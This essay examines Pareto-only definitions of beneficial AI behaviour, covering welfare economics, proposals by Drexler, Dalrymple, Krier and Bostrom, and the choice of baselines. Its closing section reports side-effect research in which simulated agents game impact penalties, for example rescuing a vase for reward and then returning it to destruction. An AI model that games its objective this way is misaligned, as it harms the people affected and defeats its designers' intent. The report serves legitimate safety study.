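# What Pareto-only definitions of beneficial behavior leave out of AI alignment

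## What does it mean to count only Pareto improvements as good?

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Under some proposals in AI alignment, an AI should look for Pareto improvements. The strictest version defines an action as beneficial only if it is a Pareto improvement.

Welfare means how well a person's life goes. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and the main candidates are satisfied preferences, happiness, and objective goods such as health and friendship. Utility is the number that represents a person's welfare. If *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility of person *i* in situation *x*, then *x* is a Pareto improvement on *y* when *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*) for every person *i* and *u*ᵢ(*x*) > *u*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one. A situation is Pareto efficient (or "Pareto optimal") when no Pareto improvement on it is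 available. The Pareto principle is the claim that every Pareto improvement is a change for the better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes a more cautious variant that applies only to changes from which everybody gains.

Which actions count as Pareto improvements depends on what "better off" means. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who wants to drink a can of paint. If being better off means having more of one's present wants satisfied, then handing over the paint is a Pareto improvement, as long as nobody else minds. The paper prefers to read "better off" as better off all things considered and in the long run, though it grants that people's own preferences are usually the best available guide to that.

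### Why economists adopted the criterion

Until the 1930s, most welfare economists were utilitarians who added up the welfare of different people. One of their standard arguments favoured redistribution. The more income a person has, the less an extra pound is worth to them, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total welfare, provided that production does not suffer.

Robbins (1932) argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people." If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers *n* to *m*, they can ask him or watch what he picks. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking both men settles nothing, since each may insist that his own satisfaction is greater, and a blood test would not measure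 satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who held that members of his own caste drew ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior one. Western democrats might find this hateful, but Robbins thought they could not show it to be false.

Robbins held that comparing the size of one person's gain with another's loss, known as an interpersonal comparison, requires a value judgment and so lies outside positive science. He did not conclude that people should stop making such comparisons. He thought a society could treat its members as equally capable of satisfaction, on grounds of convenience or of ultimate obligation. In a later comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of the dispute as very slender.

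Many economists drew a more drastic lesson. Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that the "new welfare economics" of the 1940s onwards kept only one basic test of social improvement, the Pareto comparison. The test was attractive because it needs only each person's own ranking of the alternatives, but it gives no verdict on policies that hurt somebody, as most public policies do. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend it by approving any change whose winners could compensate its losers, whether or not they actually did so. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, describes how this extension produced contradictory verdicts, and how the economist Ian Little pointed out in 1950 that recommending such a change is itself a value judgment.

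Whether Robbins was right about the status of these comparisons is still open. Sen argued in *On Ethics and Economics* that it was a mistake to regard them as an ethical activity, but the book's reviewer in the London Review of Books was "not so sure". Even if Robbins was right, people who have to act can still make the comparisons, as long as they admit that they are making value judgments. This applies to the designers of an AI system, because choosing what it should do is not a problem in positive science.

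### Three people and four policies

Suppose a decision affects only Ana, Ben and Cleo, and four policies are available. Policy A leaves things as they are. A welfare level of 0 means destitution.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no change) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 15 | 15 |

Four policies make six pairs, and the Pareto criterion ranks one of them.

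| Change | Who gains | Who loses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Ana 1, Ben 1 | nobody | B is better |
| A to C | Ana 8 | Cleo 5 | unranked |
| A to D | Ben 10, Cleo 10 | Ana 1 | unranked |
| B to C | Ana 7 | Ben 1, Cleo 5 | unranked |
| B to D | Ben 9, Cleo 10 | Ana 2 | unranked |
| C to D | Ben 10, Cleo 15 | Ana 9 | unranked |

The criterion leaves A and D unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good. If they were equally good, then B, which is better than A, would also have to be better than D, but the criterion does not rank B above D.

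Most readers will find the move from A to D an easy case because Ana loses one point and the others gain ten each, but that judgment already compares gains and losses between people. If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by 100, her column becomes 500, 600, 1,300 and 400. She still ranks the four policies in the same order, and every verdict in the second table stays the same, but her loss under D is now 100 points against a combined gain of 20 for the others. A criterion that uses only each person's own ordering gives the same result in both cases. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss of information in AI work that combines many people's preferences. Developers can avoid the paradoxes of voting by keeping only the rankings on which everyone agrees, but the result is a partial order, and it discards a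 good deal of information if people's rankings came from underlying scores.

Three of the four policies, B, C and D, are Pareto efficient. C is efficient even though it leaves Cleo destitute while Ana has 13, because every alternative that helps Cleo takes something from Ana. Sen says that Pareto efficiency "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues", and he once told a seminar that even a "perfectly disgusting" society could meet the standard.

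The Pareto criterion does not rank every efficient policy above every inefficient one. Policy A is inefficient because B is a Pareto improvement on it. Policy C is efficient, but the criterion does not rank it above A. A's inefficiency is a reason to prefer B to A, but not a reason to prefer C.

### From the Pareto principle to the Pareto-only definition

According to the Pareto principle, any Pareto improvement is a change for the better. The Pareto-only definition makes the converse claim, that a change is beneficial *only if* it is a Pareto improvement, and this does not follow from the principle.

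There are 24 ways to put the four policies in order from best to worst without ties. The Pareto principle requires only that B come above A, which rules out twelve and leaves twelve. A utilitarian who adds up the numbers gets totals of 15, 17, 18 and 34, and so the order D, C, B, A. Someone who looks first at the worst-off person, and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off, gets B, A, D, C. They disagree about nearly everything, including whether Cleo's destitution is a price worth paying for Ana's gain. Both accept the Pareto principle. (Both also compare welfare between people, as does any rule that completes the ranking by giving each person's welfare a weight.)

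The Pareto-only definition, by contrast, is incompatible with the utilitarian view that moving from A to D does a great deal of good. Under this definition, the move is not beneficial, because Ana drops from 5 to 4. The Pareto principle is hard to dispute because nobody has a complaint when one person gains and no one loses. But that reasoning doesn't establish that when someone does lose, their complaint always outweighs the gains to others.

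*Equity and the Pareto Principle* separates the two halves of a thesis about duty, that an action ought to be done if and only if it is a Pareto improvement. It rejects the "only if" half because, for example, a university ought to hire the best-qualified candidate even if this leaves the other candidates worse off. Whether a rejected candidate has lost anything depends on the baseline, the situation the result is compared with, and a reviewer of the paper objected on that ground. The paper also gives the more dramatic examples of war and shipwreck, where some people may have to bear a loss if others are to survive.

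The "if" half is more plausible but needs qualifying. When one Pareto improvement would help somebody a little and an alternative one would help somebody else a lot, there is no duty to choose the first. The paper concludes that a Pareto improvement is at most something that ought to be done unless other obligations outweigh it. This is no objection to the Pareto principle as a claim about what is better, because a Pareto improvement is still better than the status quo even if another option is better than both.

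The Pareto-only definition can be confused with a requirement that outcomes be Pareto *optimal*. The political scientist Sean Ingham, whom the paper quotes, reports that economists typically think good laws and policies must meet this requirement, though few think meeting it is enough to make them good. Requiring an optimal outcome excludes A and admits B, C and D, whereas requiring the action to be an improvement on A admits only B. Economists who accept the first requirement have not endorsed the second, so their view does not support an AI designer's choice of a Pareto-only target.

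### Three readings of a failed test

Suppose B is unavailable and an AI system has to choose between leaving things as they are and carrying out D. D fails the Pareto test. The AI's choice then depends on what its designers take failing the test to mean.

They may take it as a prohibition. The AI then stays at A, and Ben and Cleo each go without ten points so that Ana can keep one. The same rule also stops the AI from choosing C, which would have ruined Cleo. In effect, everyone affected has a veto, whether their loss would be trivial or catastrophic.

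They may instead treat the test as a rule for awarding credit. The AI may then carry out D if a user asks for it, but D does not count as beneficial, so an AI that seeks out beneficial things to do will never propose it. The definition also gives the AI no more reason to decline a request for C than a request for D. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that when economists define a word that already carries strong approval, such as "optimal", they implicitly recommend whatever falls under it. Withholding "beneficial" from D, and from every other action with a loser, similarly implies that such actions have nothing to recommend them.

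Or the designers may hold that the criterion gives no verdict when some people gain and others lose. This keeps the Pareto principle but gives up the Pareto-only definition. It is the most defensible position of the three, but the AI then needs a second rule to decide what to do in these cases, which include five of the six pairs of policies here. If that rule is "when in doubt, do nothing", the AI stays at A, as it would under a prohibition. If it is "when in doubt, do what the user asks", the AI carries out C or D on request, as it would if the test were used only to award credit. A developer can therefore describe a system as neutral about trade-offs even though its default rule already decides them.

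### Who counts, and compared with what

All these verdicts are based on counting Ana, Ben and Cleo. Suppose that Ana is the AI's user, Ben is its operator (the business that deploys it), and Cleo is a third party, someone affected by the AI's actions who is neither a user nor an operator. If the test covers only users and operators, the move from A to C becomes a Pareto improvement, because Ana goes from 5 to 13, Ben stays at 5, and Cleo's destitution isn't counted. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* gives a grimmer example, in which Fred and Roger freely agree to exchange a sum of money for Roger's slave, Shalimar, and both men expect to be better off.

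Counting more people makes the Pareto test harder to pass, because each person added might lose from the change. If AI systems have welfare and it counts, then even the move from A to B fails the test whenever carrying it out leaves the AI worse off.

The starting point matters as much. Moving from A to C fails the test because Cleo loses 5, and moving from C back to A fails because Ana loses 8.

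## Who has proposed win-win targets for AI, and why?

People who have proposed win-win targets for AI differ on whose gains count, what starting point to measure them from, and how strictly they mean "everyone". Some want an outcome for the whole world that nearly everybody would prefer to the present, while others set a condition on a single piece of software.

### Growth large enough for everyone to gain

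In a 2018 talk in London, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for what he called "Paretotopian goal alignment". He was looking for futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer. His 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes outcomes where "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off" than in the current state. He wants to align the goals of states, companies and other human groups. AI could enormously expand the world's productive capacity, and Drexler thinks this prospect would give rivals a reason to cooperate if they understood it in advance.

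His argument uses a simple model in which Ana and Ben each hold half of one unit of resources, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of what they hold. Doubling a person's resources therefore always adds 0.69 to their utility. The table shows how each fares, compared with having half a unit, when the total stays fixed, grows by 50%, or grows a thousandfold.

| Total resources | Split (Ana/Ben) | Change for Ana | Change for Ben |
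|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90/10 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | 50/50 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| 1.5 | 90/10 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 50/50 | +6.91 | +6.91 |
| 1,000 | 90/10 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

With a fixed total, Ana can gain only at Ben's expense. Growth of 50% lets both of them gain, but Ben still loses badly if Ana takes 90%. Once the total has grown more than fivefold, even a 90/10 split is a Pareto improvement, because Ben's tenth is more than the half unit he started with. After a thousandfold expansion, his tenth is 200 times what he had. Drexler concludes that greed no longer makes sense. On a natural log scale, taking 90% instead of half gains Ana an extra 0.59, which is small beside the 6.91 she would gain from an even split, and trying to seize the larger share could start a conflict in which she loses far more.

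But the step from half to 90% is worth 0.59 in both worlds, because a logarithm depends only on ratios, so on this measure people have as much reason to be greedy as before. Drexler concedes this in a footnote. Going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 and going from $100 million to $200 million are equal gains in logarithmic utility, yet he expects most people to care far more about the first. He therefore adds the premise that people judge gains from their starting position, and to someone with $100,000, $100 million and $200 million look much alike. This premise also requires people to make, in effect, one decision about the whole expansion. If the growth came in stages, and people got used to each new level before bargaining over the next, the larger share could matter to them as much as before.

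The conclusion might survive without that premise if utility flattens out faster than a logarithm. If utility were −1/*q* for a quantity of resources *q*, going from half to 90% of the resources would add 0.89 to utility before the expansion and 0.00089 after it. Drexler mentions that people can satisfy some desires completely, but also that the value they place on power over others "remains problematic". More resources would not obviously satisfy that desire.

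The risk of conflict also helps, depending on what happens to a loser. Suppose a failed grab sends Ana back to her original half unit. After the expansion she would be risking 6.91 to gain 0.59, which is a bad bet if the chance of failure is above about 8%. If failure only leaves her with the 10% share, she should try whenever the chance of failure is below 27%, with or without the expansion. So abundance makes Ana more cautious when fighting would destroy the abundance, but not when it would only change who gets most of it.

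Nora Ammann, who drafted *gradual paths to collective flourishing* (2026) with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, takes up Drexler's idea. She imagines coalitions of humans and AI systems that keep finding Pareto-improving agreements, and she grants that the rich typically get richer in such trades. She thinks this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth is growing exponentially. If Alice starts with 2 units and Bob with 1, and both double their holdings every year, Bob reaches each level just one year after Alice. After ten years she has 2,048 units and he has 1,024. The Pareto criterion does not settle whether that gap is narrow or wide. A future in which Alice's holdings doubled every year and Bob's never changed would also satisfy it.

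### Choosing among the win-win outcomes

A thousandfold expansion makes many Pareto improvements possible, so someone must choose among them. Drexler asks for a "reasonable division of gains" without defining one. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes under the name davidad, has proposed a procedure for choosing.

Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, sets out thirteen problems and how he hopes to solve them. The last concerns "pivotal processes", which are uses of AI that would change the course of the world. He holds that people are ethically obliged to propose processes "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", judged by both the citizens' own standards and an impersonal standard of well-being. He lists "moral philosophy?" as one reason. His other reason is practical, that engineers and governments need to feel good about what they are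 working on and be able to work together without hiding their goals.

The wording is weaker than the Pareto-only definition because "as close as possible" allows a plan with some losers if no better plan exists. It is also stronger, because "fair" rules out some plans from which nobody loses. Dalrymple does not offer it as a test for everything an AI does. For the systems he wants to build first, he would specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.

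To choose a plan, he would let all stakeholders submit their own models and goals, then search for a Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if bargaining failed. If it did fail, a "random dictator", a person picked by lottery, would decide. In the comments under the list, he clarified that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence.

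The clarification can change the result. Suppose Ana and Ben would each have a welfare of 5 without superintelligence, and four plans are available.

| Plan | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 0 |
| X | 14 | 7 |
| Y | 11 | 10 |
| Z | 6 | 12 |

If the dictator could choose anything, Ana would pick W and Ben would pick Z. With even odds of being dictator, Ana could expect (20 + 6)/2 = 13 and Ben (0 + 12)/2 = 6. Only X gives both of them more than that, so the bargaining ends at X. Dalrymple's clarification rules out W, which leaves Ben below 5. Ana would now pick X and Ben would still pick Z, so they could expect 10 and 9.5. Only Y is better for both, so the bargaining ends at Y, and Ana no longer gets a better deal by being willing to ruin Ben.

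This method also makes no interpersonal comparisons. If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by 100, every product of gains is also multiplied by 100, so the same plan still has the highest product. The method needs more than each person's ranking of the plans, because the result depends on the size of Ana's gain from X relative to her own gain from Y. It also needs at least one Pareto improvement, and Thomas Cederborg replied to Dalrymple that there may be none if some people count any benefit to "heretics" as a loss.

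### Paying the people who would lose

Some changes harm people but produce enough gains to compensate them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, suggests that AI could arrange the payments. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that suits both if bargaining were cheap and easy. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing the deal usually costs too much. Krier imagines each person having an AI agent to do this work.

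A delivery truck's agent, for instance, would see a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to find a price that every homeowner accepts. Kaldor and Hicks asked only whether the winners could compensate the losers, but in Krier's scheme the winners actually pay. Nobody loses if each homeowner has named an honest price.

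Krier does not insist on unanimity, though. A homeowner might demand an absurd sum to block the building or extract more money. Krier would let habitual overbidders lose voting weight or pay a fee based on the price they name, and he would require any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people who would have gained from it. He would also settle questions about community values by a vote in which rich and poor count equally. Someone who loses such a vote or pays the fee may well end up worse off.

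In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) want people compensated for a different kind of loss, the risk that superintelligence goes catastrophically wrong. They argue that a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They call this "universal benefit" and extend it to everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence and anyone else the transition could harm.

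Someone who receives a share of the benefits can still end up worse off. The girl might lose something worth more to her than the payment, and a payment that comes only if things go well doesn't help her if they go badly. The paper uses the Pareto criterion only to define efficiency, and many different distributions can be efficient.

Bostrom and his co-authors also favour some redistribution. Nobody yet knows who will profit most from superintelligence, and an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. Most parties would therefore do well to agree now that the eventual winners will share their gains, as a kind of insurance. Such an agreement could be a Pareto improvement judged by people's expectations before the outcome is known (ex ante), but not judged by the outcome itself (ex post), because the winners would have been richer without it.

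Bostrom and colleagues also argue from how much wealth there could be. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its recent size, 5% of output would pay every person $40,000 a year. They think the case for such a policy would then be stronger than today's case for a basic income, because it would cost a smaller fraction of output and do far more good. Here they are weighing the taxpayers' loss against the recipients' gain. The paper describes directions in which the prospect of superintelligence should move people's policies, whatever their politics, and doesn't endorse any single moral standard.

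### A gain for every type of user

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) give the most exact condition in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. They model an algorithm that narrows a long list of options to a short menu, from which a person picks. People differ in what they like, and they sometimes fail to recognise which option they would like best. The algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type of user has higher expected utility with it than when choosing alone.

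In an example from Song and colleagues, Alice prefers the first of three routes, but a tenth of the time she mistakes the second for the best. If an app shows her only the first and third routes, she always chooses correctly. The app helps her even though it doesn't share her ranking. They prove that, for someone who cares only about getting their favourite option, the ideal algorithm ranks the favourite first and all the others in reverse order of preference.

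A whole population is harder to please. If 99% of users share the same tastes and 1% have completely different tastes, an algorithm that maximises total welfare will serve the majority, and the minority may do worse than they would alone. Adding some randomness to the options it shows can fix this, because the minority gain a lot when an option they love occasionally appears, and everyone else mostly ignores it.

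Sometimes no algorithm achieves uplift. Suppose a menu has room for only two of three dishes, and there are three types of diner, each of whom likes a different dish and nothing else. Whatever mix of menus the algorithm uses, at least one dish will be missing at least a third of the time. If diners can find their own dish more than two-thirds of the time without the algorithm, at least one type is worse off with it. Song and colleagues prove that deciding whether uplift is possible is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Finding the menu with the highest total welfare is also NP-hard, so this difficulty doesn't particularly favor maximizing total welfare over seeking uplift.

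Requiring uplift usually reduces total welfare. The largest drop in the researchers' simulations was about 3.5%, from 0.989 to 0.954. They also simulated menus offering three of five kinds of sushi, using survey rankings from about 5,000 people. At most levels of human accuracy, the menu with the highest total welfare benefited substantially fewer people than the menu that followed the most common ranking. As the simulated diners got better at choosing for themselves, every menu eventually helped a smaller share of them.

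Uplift is stricter than a Pareto improvement because every type of user has to gain, not just avoid losing. But it covers only users. An app that saves every driver time by sending them all down a quiet residential street achieves uplift even if the residents object. The training method in *GTAlign* (2025) likewise aims to raise the welfare of two parties, the user and the language model. Song and colleagues think total welfare could be a better goal than uplift in some contexts, and that designers should choose between them deliberately.

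### The case for aiming at win-win outcomes

A Pareto test avoids the interpersonal comparisons of welfare that Robbins thought no observation could settle. People with opposed moral and political views can accept a change that passes the test without agreeing on whose welfare counts for more, and the developer doesn't have to impose an answer on them.

Win-win plans also give everyone a reason to go along. A party that expects to lose has a motive to block the plan, sabotage it or lie about what it wants. Drexler hopes for policies acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. If each prefers the plan to the present, none needs to fight to stop it. They may still fight over who gains most, as Krier's homeowner does when holding out for a higher price, so the argument works best where conflict would harm everyone badly.

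The girl in Azerbaijan cannot block anything, so a bargain between powerful parties could ignore her. A Pareto test that counts everyone gives her the same veto as a government, whether or not she could retaliate against anyone who harmed her. This may be the test's most attractive feature.

Another reason is that powerful AI systems will make mistakes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a welfare of 5, and a plan would actually leave them with 8, 5 and 0, lowering the total from 15 to 13. If an AI that judges plans by total welfare mistakenly expects Ana to end up with 13, it calculates a total of 18 and goes ahead, leaving Cleo destitute. A Pareto test would reject the plan despite the same error, because Cleo loses. The danger of relying on totals grows with the number of plans an AI compares, since the plan with the highest estimated total is likely to be one whose benefits the AI has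 overestimated. A Pareto test can still go wrong if the AI overlooks Cleo's loss, but it only requires the AI to get the direction of each person's change right, not its size.

This last argument supports a limit on harm more directly than it supports a Pareto-only definition. For example, a rule that no one may lose more than two points would also protect Cleo, but it would still allow a plan that takes one point from Ana and gives Ben and Cleo ten each. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, maximising total welfare subject to bounds on harm to individuals or groups.

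### Does anyone hold the strict definition?

None of these writers holds the Pareto-only definition. Song and colleagues come closest in form, but they treat uplift as one possible goal and leave out third parties. Dalrymple counts all citizens, which is the closest match in scope, but he asks only for an approximation, and only for world-changing plans.

Work on training AI models uses the Pareto criterion more modestly. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study reward models, which score an AI's possible responses during training. They treat principles such as helpfulness and non-toxicity as voters. Earlier work had shown that a reward model can score a response above one that is both more helpful and less toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy look for ways to prevent this. A reward model that meets their Pareto requirement can still trade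 some helpfulness for less toxicity.

The term "beneficial" can also be defined without reference to Pareto improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, accepting correction, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. None of these traits requires a Pareto improvement. One is noticing imbalances of power and helping protect the weaker party, which the model might do at the stronger party's expense.

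A developer could still arrive at the strict definition by dropping "almost" from Drexler's description, or "as close as possible" from Dalrymple's, and testing every action against the result instead of treating it as a hope for the world as a whole.

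## Better off compared with what?

The Pareto criterion gives no verdict on anything until someone specifies a baseline.

Suppose a factory earns 10 by dumping waste in a river, and the villagers downstream lose 15. The table uses a clean river as the baseline, with the factory and the villagers each at 0.

| Situation | Factory | Villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean river | 0 | 0 |
| Polluted river | 10 | −15 |
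| Clean river, and the villagers pay the factory 12 | 12 | −12 |

If the baseline is the polluted river, a ban on dumping fails the test because the factory loses 10. If the baseline is the clean river, the dumping fails because the villagers lose 15.

The villagers could pay the factory 12 to stop. Compared with the polluted river, the factory gains 2 and the villagers gain 3, so the deal passes the Pareto test. But compared with the clean river, the villagers lose 12 and the factory gains 12.

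Coase thought it was a mistake to ask only how to restrain the polluter. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) quotes his reason: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." A ban harms the factory just as dumping harms the villagers, so someone has to decide which of them is entitled to the river. If the factory is, it will accept any payment above 10 to stop dumping, and the villagers will offer up to 15. If the villagers are, the factory would have to pay them more than 15 for permission to dump, which it can't do out of earnings of 10. The river is clean either way when bargaining costs nothing, but in the first case the villagers are poorer by whatever they paid. The Pareto test can't settle who should hold the entitlement, because it needs a baseline first.

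The villagers must also have enough money to pay the factory to stop. If they have only 8 between them, a factory entitled to dump will go on dumping.

### Starting from where people are

A Pareto test that starts from the present gives everyone a veto over change, and some economists have wanted politics to work roughly this way. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to fund it, and pass it only by a nearly unanimous vote. He recognised that taxes approved this way would be just only if the existing distribution of property was just.

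James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the idea in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that requiring unanimous consent is the same as requiring compensation, since people who would lose from a change will agree to it once someone pays them enough. In their example, which resembles the river, a factory's smoke damages nearby houses, and the government taxes the homeowners to compensate the factory's owners for installing a filter. They call the harm to outsiders "only apparent and not real" if no such scheme could win everyone's agreement even with costless bargaining. By that standard, the pollution does no real harm to villagers who have only 8 to spend.

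Buchanan and Tullock did not want a unanimous vote on every decision. Bargaining takes time, and people hold out for better terms. Someone who doesn't know which side they will be on in future votes might prefer majority rule because they expect to do better under it overall. Everyone could therefore agree to a constitution under which later decisions make some people worse off.

Critics object that a unanimity requirement protects whatever people already hold, however they came to hold it. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, uses the abolition of slavery as a test case. Buchanan analysed all institutions, including slavery, as if they had arisen from agreements. He argued that where one person can kill another, the weaker may accept enslavement to stay alive. He meant this to explain slavery, not to justify it, and he thought slavery was plainly unfair. But he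 held that a reform needs the consent of everyone whose rights it changes. He allowed reformers to override people who unreasonably block a change that harms nobody, but this exception doesn't cover slaveowners, because abolition takes away something they hold. Meadowcroft therefore concludes that Buchanan's principles give slaveowners a veto.

When Britain abolished slavery in its territories in 1833, the government compensated the slaveowners. Meadowcroft grants that this may have been the least bad option if it avoided a conflict like the American Civil War, although it rewarded the perpetrators and their heirs still benefit from the money. The compensation resembles the villagers' payment to the factory, except that taxpayers paid it. If the baseline is a world in which everyone is free, the owners lost nothing that they should have been compensated for.

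In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) defends his starting point by saying, "We start from here, from where we are." He later added that there is no other place to start from, and that accepting this implies neither approval nor disapproval of how things stand. He also thought unanimity was the only test of improvement that did not impose somebody's values on everyone else. Another argument is practical. People with power will often fight to keep it, and compensating them for giving it up may be the only peaceful way to change things.

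The philosopher David Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan replied that a slave whom the master would recapture has no feasible independent life against which slavery could be shown to be coercive. But this makes the baseline depend on what the master is prepared to do, so he counts as doing less harm the more thoroughly he closes off the slave's alternatives.

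Buchanan is right that reformers have to begin with the world as it is, and that someone negotiating abolition has to deal with the existing slaveowners. But that doesn't mean freeing slaves without paying their owners does no good. If the starting point implies neither approval nor disapproval, as Buchanan says, it can't justify a definition of "beneficial" that excludes uncompensated abolition.

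Meadowcroft's remedy is a right of exit, which would let people leave arrangements they find intolerable even without the other side's consent. This removes the slaveowner's veto, but it doesn't help much with the river, because villagers who are free to move away still need to know whether the factory owes them clean water. Setting a fair baseline requires judging who is entitled to what, and economists adopted the Pareto test partly to avoid such contested judgments.

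### An AI that has already changed the world

The win-win proposals for AI also use different baselines. Drexler compares outcomes with the current state, while Dalrymple compares them with a world without superintelligence. Suppose Ben's income would double without superintelligence but rise by only half under a plan. The plan would leave Ben better off than he is now but worse off than he would have been without superintelligence.

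The choice matters more once an AI has been acting for a while. Suppose an AI has run the factory for a year, and the river is now in the polluted state described above. If the company had never deployed the AI, its human managers would have dumped less, leaving the factory at 4 and the villagers at −6. If the AI stopped acting today, the untended waste tanks would overflow, leaving the factory at 0 and the villagers at −20. The table compares four plans with the present state, the world without the AI, the AI doing nothing from now on, and a fair starting point in which the villagers are entitled to a clean river. Each pair of numbers gives the factory's welfare and then the villagers'.

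| Plan | Present state (10, −15) | No AI (4, −6) | AI does nothing from now on (0, −20) | Entitlement to a clean river (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dumping (10, −15) | no change | villagers lose 9 | passes | villagers lose 15 |
| Stop (0, 0) | factory loses 10 | factory loses 4 | passes | no change |
| Stop, villagers pay 12 (12, −12) | passes | villagers lose 6 | passes | villagers lose 12 |
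| Stop, villagers pay 5 (5, −5) | factory loses 5 | passes | passes | villagers lose 5 |

If the present is the baseline, how the river became polluted makes no difference. The factory can still demand at least 10 to give up the proceeds, even though the AI caused much of the damage. A harm the AI did by mistake yesterday is part of today's baseline, so undoing it fails the test if anyone has profited from the harm.

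If the baseline is a world without the AI, everything the AI has done counts, and the price of a clean river falls to between 4 and 6. But somebody has to estimate how things would have gone, which may be feasible for one factory after one year and would be much harder after AI had spent a decade transforming an economy. The villagers also still have to pay to prevent the smaller amount of pollution that the human managers would have caused.

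All four plans, even the plan to keep dumping, pass if the comparison is with the AI doing nothing from now on, because people have come to depend on the AI and its sudden absence would be a disaster. The more they depend on it, the worse it can treat them while still leaving them better off than if it stopped.

If the villagers are entitled to a clean river, none of the plans counts as an improvement. Stopping the dumping only gives them what they were owed, so it is not beneficial either under a Pareto-only definition with this baseline.

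### Baselines in research on side effects

Between about 2018 and 2021, AI researchers faced a version of this problem while trying to stop AI agents from causing unnecessary damage. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by seeking reward. At each step, the agent's total reward was its task reward minus β × *d*, where *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the weight of this penalty. Their preferred measures of *d* were based on what the agent could still bring about rather than on anyone's welfare, but the penalty still required a baseline. They tested three baselines in small simulated worlds.

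The simplest baseline was the starting state. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would have been an irreversible departure from the starting state, so the agent took the dish off the belt only to stop the customer from eating it.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. It avoids this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A Pareto test with this baseline would also allow an AI to cure a patient and later withdraw the cure, because the patient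 would be no worse off than if the AI had never acted.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safe, the baseline includes a safe vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But the simplest version doesn't count delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the breakage is already part of the baseline by the time the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by projecting both situations forward and comparing their futures. Combined with a measure of *d* that reflected the amount of damage, this version avoided the bad behaviour in their simulations.

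It has a different weakness. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for this when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. They also point out that doing nothing can be disastrous for an AI driving a car on a motorway. "Inaction" is also ambiguous, because an AI that is switched on but idle can affect its surroundings in ways that an undeployed AI cannot. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new baseline that would let an agent undo its harmful side effects without also undoing the purpose of its task.

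### Deals that are better whatever would have happened

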